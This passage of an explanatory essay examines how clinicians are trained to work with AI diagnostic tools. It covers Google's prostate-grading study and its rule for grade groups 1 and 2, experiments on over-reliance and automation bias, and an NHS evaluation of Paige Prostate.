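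The pathologists in *Hello AI* had put more emphasis on who labelled the data, probably because the ground truth for Gleason grading is expert opinion. Whether a cancer came back is much less a matter of opinion, but the risk can vary a lot between groups of patients. Mingels and colleagues describe how doctors used a tool called INFLUENCE on the wrong group. It was designed to estimate the risk that breast cancer would return after curative treatment, but doctors used it to help choose the first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations.

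Mingels and colleagues showed the participants three existing formats for describing a model, including Google's Model Cards, which are one- or two-page summaries. None contained everything the participants wanted in a form they could use. The clinicians asked for a short summary inside the software, with more detail on demand, but they disagreed about pop-up warnings, which some expected to ignore. The researchers acknowledge that many of the clinicians didn't seem to understand AI in depth, which may have kept them from expressing all their needs. The researchers had interviewed AI experts partly to fill this gap. The experts suggested, for example, that a model should show how uncertain each prediction is, so that doctors could recognise unusual cases.

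Users of language models ask for some of the same things. *From keywords to semantics* (2025) examined how researchers, rather than clinicians, felt about using these models to find data. The researchers wanted a clear account of the model's limitations and sources, as well as its version number, its release date and who was responsible for it. The version also matters for a medical assistant, because a company can replace the model without changing the interface, and what a doctor has learned about how strict the old model was or what it tended to miss may not apply to the new one.

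## Putting the onboarding findings to use

The Google group put the interview findings to use when it prepared 20 pathologists to test an assistant for grading prostate biopsies. The assistant displayed its predictions over the tissue in a digital slide viewer, and the pathologists could hide them. In the reader study by Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues, *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment* (2020), every pathologist graded every biopsy both with and without the AI. Because of this fully crossed design, differences in the pathologists' skill or the difficulty of the slides could not favour either condition.

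The researchers compared each grade with the judgment of subspecialists in urological pathology. In a 2021 case study of how the group made the training materials, Cai and colleagues write that with the AI, participants agreed with the subspecialists significantly more often, took less time and reported more confidence. The case study's figures for 17 of the participants average about 75% accuracy with the AI and 70% without it.

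A gain of five points doesn't rule out over-reliance. Because of the AI, a pathologist might correct ten mistakes per 100 biopsies but also abandon five correct grades. Someone who corrected five mistakes and abandoned no correct grades would have the same net gain, and both might feel more confident. The training materials had to help pathologists recognise which of the AI's suggestions to double-check.

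Participants read a slide deck before the first biopsy and received a short summary each week of the eight-week study. The deck gave instructions for the software and described the training data, the qualifications of the pathologists who had labelled it, and the information the model did and did not use. It also compared the assistant's strengths and weaknesses with those of general pathologists and suggested how to work with the assistant accordingly.

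### How pathologists' questions changed the project

At first the group couldn't answer some of the questions from the interviews, such as how well the model performed on crushed tissue. The experts who labelled the slides had recorded only Gleason grades, because the model's main task was to predict those. Without labels for crushed tissue, the engineers couldn't calculate an error rate for it. More labelling would take a lot of the experts' time, so the team put it off.

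The team returned to the problem when the model's performance began to level off and the engineers hoped that targeting its typical errors would help. Experts then labelled tissue artefacts and sub-patterns of pattern 5, among other things. The new labels helped improve the model and supplied figures for the training materials. The case study lists this relabelling among the effects of pathologists' requests, but by its own account the team did it mainly to improve the model.

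Pathologists more directly influenced what the engineers optimised. Missed tumours worried them more than false alarms did, so the engineers retuned the model to put more weight on detecting patches of tumour. The engineers also collected more examples of artefacts and pre-cancerous growths, which some pathologists had said they found difficult themselves.

To warn users about errors that no human would make, such as the half-cancerous gland, the team first had to collect examples from its own engineers, who had built different parts of the model, knew about different oddities, and kept no common list. The team then wrote a short explanation of why such errors happen, and found that the explanation needed one or two concrete examples to be memorable.

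The group also wrote a list of questions to help other teams produce their own materials. When asked what the model took as input, one engineer wrote "images and metadata", which gives a doctor little to act on. The researchers then asked what information a doctor would normally consider that the model did not receive, and what the model received that the user could not see. The engineer then mentioned, for example, that the model had not been trained on how the disease progressed over time.

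Cai and colleagues call the training materials a boundary object, a common point of reference for people who work with different methods and on different schedules. They recommend drafting such materials before the model exists, because their own team had to relabel data and redefine the model's objectives partway through. This seems sensible, since writing a draft takes much less work than relabelling slides. But the evidence comes from one project, described by the people who ran it, and developers can't list a model's actual weak spots until they can test it.

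### From accuracy figures to a rule

To the group's surprise, detailed performance figures did little to help pathologists decide when to rely on the model. Two common figures are precision and recall. For grade group 1, precision is the share of the model's group 1 reports that are correct, and recall is the share of true group 1 biopsies that the model identifies. Both compare the model with the ground truth, but a pathologist looking at a difficult slide needs to know how the model compares with their own judgment.

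Suppose two hypothetical models, A and B, each classify 200 biopsies as group 1 and are right about 170 of them, a precision of 85%. The pathologist agrees with each model on 160 of these biopsies and leans towards group 2 on the other 40. Model A is right in 30 of those 40 disagreements, and model B in 10. When they disagree, the pathologist should therefore usually defer to model A and overrule model B, but can't learn this from precision, which is the same for both.

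The engineers had already begun to compare the model with general pathologists working alone, to measure how much it could help. One of its clearest advantages was in distinguishing grade groups 1 and 2, where it could keep pathologists from putting a group 1 cancer in group 2. The group turned this into a rule that pathologists who are unsure between the two should consider the AI's suggestion carefully when its grade is group 1.

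The rule starts from the pathologist's own doubt, so it requires no arithmetic, and it leaves the decision with the pathologist. But it works in only one direction. A pathologist who follows it will recheck a grade that may be too high, but gets no reminder to check whether the AI's group 1 is too low. If the model tends to undergrade some kind of tissue, the rule could make those errors easier to miss. Specialists who rarely overgrade group 1 would also gain less from it.

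### Who remembered the rule

After the study, 17 of the 20 participants completed a survey about the training. Many said the rule was the most useful part, and several described applying it when torn between 3+3 and 3+4. Others valued knowing that subspecialists had supplied the ground truth. One thought they might otherwise have ignored the model and stuck with their first impression. A few said the warnings had prepared them for errors such as highlighted artefacts. These comments are good evidence of what participants noticed, but weaker evidence of what they would have done without the training.

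Only nine of the 17 brought up the rule, even though the group had sent everyone a weekly summary. One participant found the material hard to absorb before seeing the tool in use, and another thought they should have reread it after a couple of weeks. Cai and colleagues suggest building reminders into users' regular work. They also compared the accuracy of the nine with that of the other eight.

| Participants | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Gain |
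|---|---|---|---|
| Nine who brought up the rule | 71% | 78% | 7 points |
| Eight who did not | 69% | 72% | 3 points |

The difference between the two groups was statistically significant with the AI (p = 0.003), but they performed about equally well without it (p = 0.48), so the nine were probably not just better at grading. But the nine may have been more conscientious about the new tool, and so both remembered the training and paid more attention to the AI's output. Pathologists may also have been more likely to remember the rule if it had helped them. And some of the eight may have used the rule without mentioning it.

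The group chose this comparison after seeing the survey answers and acknowledges that the comparison cannot establish cause. The reported tests also don't show whether a gain of 7 points is reliably larger than a gain of 3, which is harder to establish with 17 people. If the rule was responsible, most of the extra gain should come from biopsies on the border between groups 1 and 2 that the AI reported as group 1, so accuracy on those cases would be a better test than accuracy across all grades.

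Even a convincing result would have shown only the value of remembering one rule. All the participants received the training materials, so the study cannot show how pathologists would have done with the same AI but no onboarding.

### Can training protect users from wrong advice?

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared people with and without onboarding, though their participants were online workers, not doctors. Their software searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. The researchers then taught participants these descriptions as rules for when to use the AI's answer and when to ignore it.

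In one task, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. People working alone were right 78.5% of the time and the AI 79.0%, but people using the AI without the training were right only 77.2% of the time. With the training, accuracy rose to 82.6%, a significant improvement. A version of the training based on an older method for finding the AI's weak spots produced 80.4%, which was not significantly better than no training. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the content of the rules mattered, and not just practice. That is possible, but the 2.2-point difference between the two trained groups is within the margin of error of nearly four points.

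In the other task, participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, a long-outdated language model. Training made no difference to accuracy, which was 74.4% with it and 75.0% without. The researchers suggest that the model's explanations often expressed uncertainty already, which helped people notice doubtful answers. The model was also far better at the questions than the participants, so they had fewer occasions to overrule it. In both tasks, even the untrained groups saw basic information about how well the AI and people performed. The experiment therefore tested lessons about particular weak spots and leaves open whether the basic information helps.

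An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had a result similar to that of the pathologists' survey. Participants had to describe an AI's strengths and weaknesses for themselves, and only half did so correctly. Those who described them correctly performed significantly better on the task.

Wrong advice can make doctors much less accurate. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Real systems may be wrong less often, but a short trial on easy cases, much like those first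 ten suggestions, could teach doctors to trust a tool before they have seen it fail.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also concludes that AI assistance can lead to errors that matter for patients, and that young pathologists are the most vulnerable. It recommends teaching them about AI's limitations early. This is reasonable, but the randomised trials of trained doctors published so far give it little direct support.

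*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most relevant of these trials, run in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included critical evaluation of the models' output. They diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

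The doctors who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received error-free ones. Since only half of their cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably larger. Twenty hours of teaching did not fully protect the doctors from these errors. It may still have helped, but without an untrained group we can't tell how much lower they would have scored without it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 participants, likewise enrolled only trained doctors. A general course is also quite different from Google's rule, which concerned one model and one decision.

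Another experiment with doctors measured helpful and harmful reliance separately. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time and gave it up in about a third of cases.

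Physicians were more likely to accept answers that came with supporting citations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They adopted 77% of correct answers with a citation and 34% of those without one, while their resistance to wrong answers was 35% with a citation and 92% without. Answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, which could explain part of the gap. Still, developers who add sources to help doctors check an AI's output should test whether doctors use them that way.

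### A commercial system in three English hospital centres

Evidence from routine care is recent and concerns a different product. In the Articulate Pro study, three National Health Service centres introduced Paige Prostate, a commercial system that flags suspicious slides and suggests Gleason scores. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,613 cases, and pathologists reported 1,049 of them with AI assistance. Paige helped design the study and write the paper but took no part in the data analysis.

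In one phase, at two of the centres, the AI served as a second reader for 386 cases. The pathologist completed and locked a report before seeing the AI's output. If the two disagreed on certain points, the pathologist had to get a colleague's opinion or another test. The study's rules required this in 142 cases, more than a third. Pathologists changed 21 reports (5.4% of cases), and local panels that included cancer specialists or urologists judged that five of the changes (1.3% of cases) could have affected care. In one of the five, a reduction from group 3 to group 2 made surveillance an option, though the patient chose treatment.

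The pathologists were not just copying the AI when they made these changes. Nineteen of the 21 were changes of grade group, and in ten of those the final grade differed from the AI's. In two, the AI had suggested a higher grade than the pathologist's initial one, and the final grade was lower than both. None of the changes moved a cancer across the line between groups 1 and 2, which Google's rule addressed. All the Articulate Pro pathologists specialized in urological pathology, so they may have needed less help there than the general pathologists for whom Google wrote the rule.

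A changed report may not be more accurate than the original. To avoid delaying results, the study had no independent expert panel to decide the true grade, and the colleague who gave the second opinion could see both the first pathologist's view and the AI's.

All 11 pathologists had training before they used the system, including mandatory sessions led by a pathologist, written documentation, and about 20 practice cases chosen as good or difficult examples of diagnoses, grades or AI outputs. A small second-read pilot then gave them time to get used to the system. This came closer than Google's slide deck to the trial period that the health professionals in Lee and colleagues' study had asked for. But since everyone had the training, the results cannot show what it contributed.

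Eight of the 11 pathologists answered the survey at the end of the study. All eight felt confident using the AI and wanted to keep using it, seven of them for every case. They were less comfortable with its grading. Five found the Gleason output easy to interpret and two did not. Three worried that it might influence their own grading, while three did not.

The pathologists ranked the AI as most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis when it had flagged nothing, and all agreed that it did not generally miss suspicious areas. In the second-read phase, it missed only 11 of the 321 cases that ended with a diagnosis of cancer or suspected cancer, or about 3%. But most patients in the study had cancer, and the AI cleared only 54 cases, so those 11 misses were a fifth of the cases it cleared. Two of the 11 were cancers, and the other nine were small areas that looked suspicious but were not conclusive,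 a category on which pathologists often disagree. In the final phase, when pathologists could see the AI's output from the start, six of 120 cleared cases were misses. This rate was lower, but the final diagnosis used to judge the AI now came from pathologists who had already seen its output.

In that final phase, pathologists also ordered fewer immunohistochemistry tests, extra stains that help settle doubtful cases. At the centre with the most cases, the share of cases in which they ordered these tests fell from 38.9% before the AI's introduction to 24.1%, and the other two centres had similar reductions. Only one of the eight survey respondents agreed that the AI might reduce these requests. The drop saves time and money if the AI gave pathologists good reason to be more certain. But some of the missing tests could have caught a mistake if pathologists relied on the AI too much, and the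 study had no independent diagnosis to show which explanation is right.

Browning and colleagues warn about over-reliance and advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue on each slide. They also describe how the AI changed one pathologist's behaviour before it had produced any output. The pathologist had noticed a tiny suspicious area and thought it was probably benign, but held off ordering an extra stain to check because the AI's reading was still to come. The AI flagged the area, and the patient turned out to have a grade group 1 cancer. Browning and colleagues count this case among the 21 reports that changed after AI assistance, although the pathologist would have ordered the stain without the AI.
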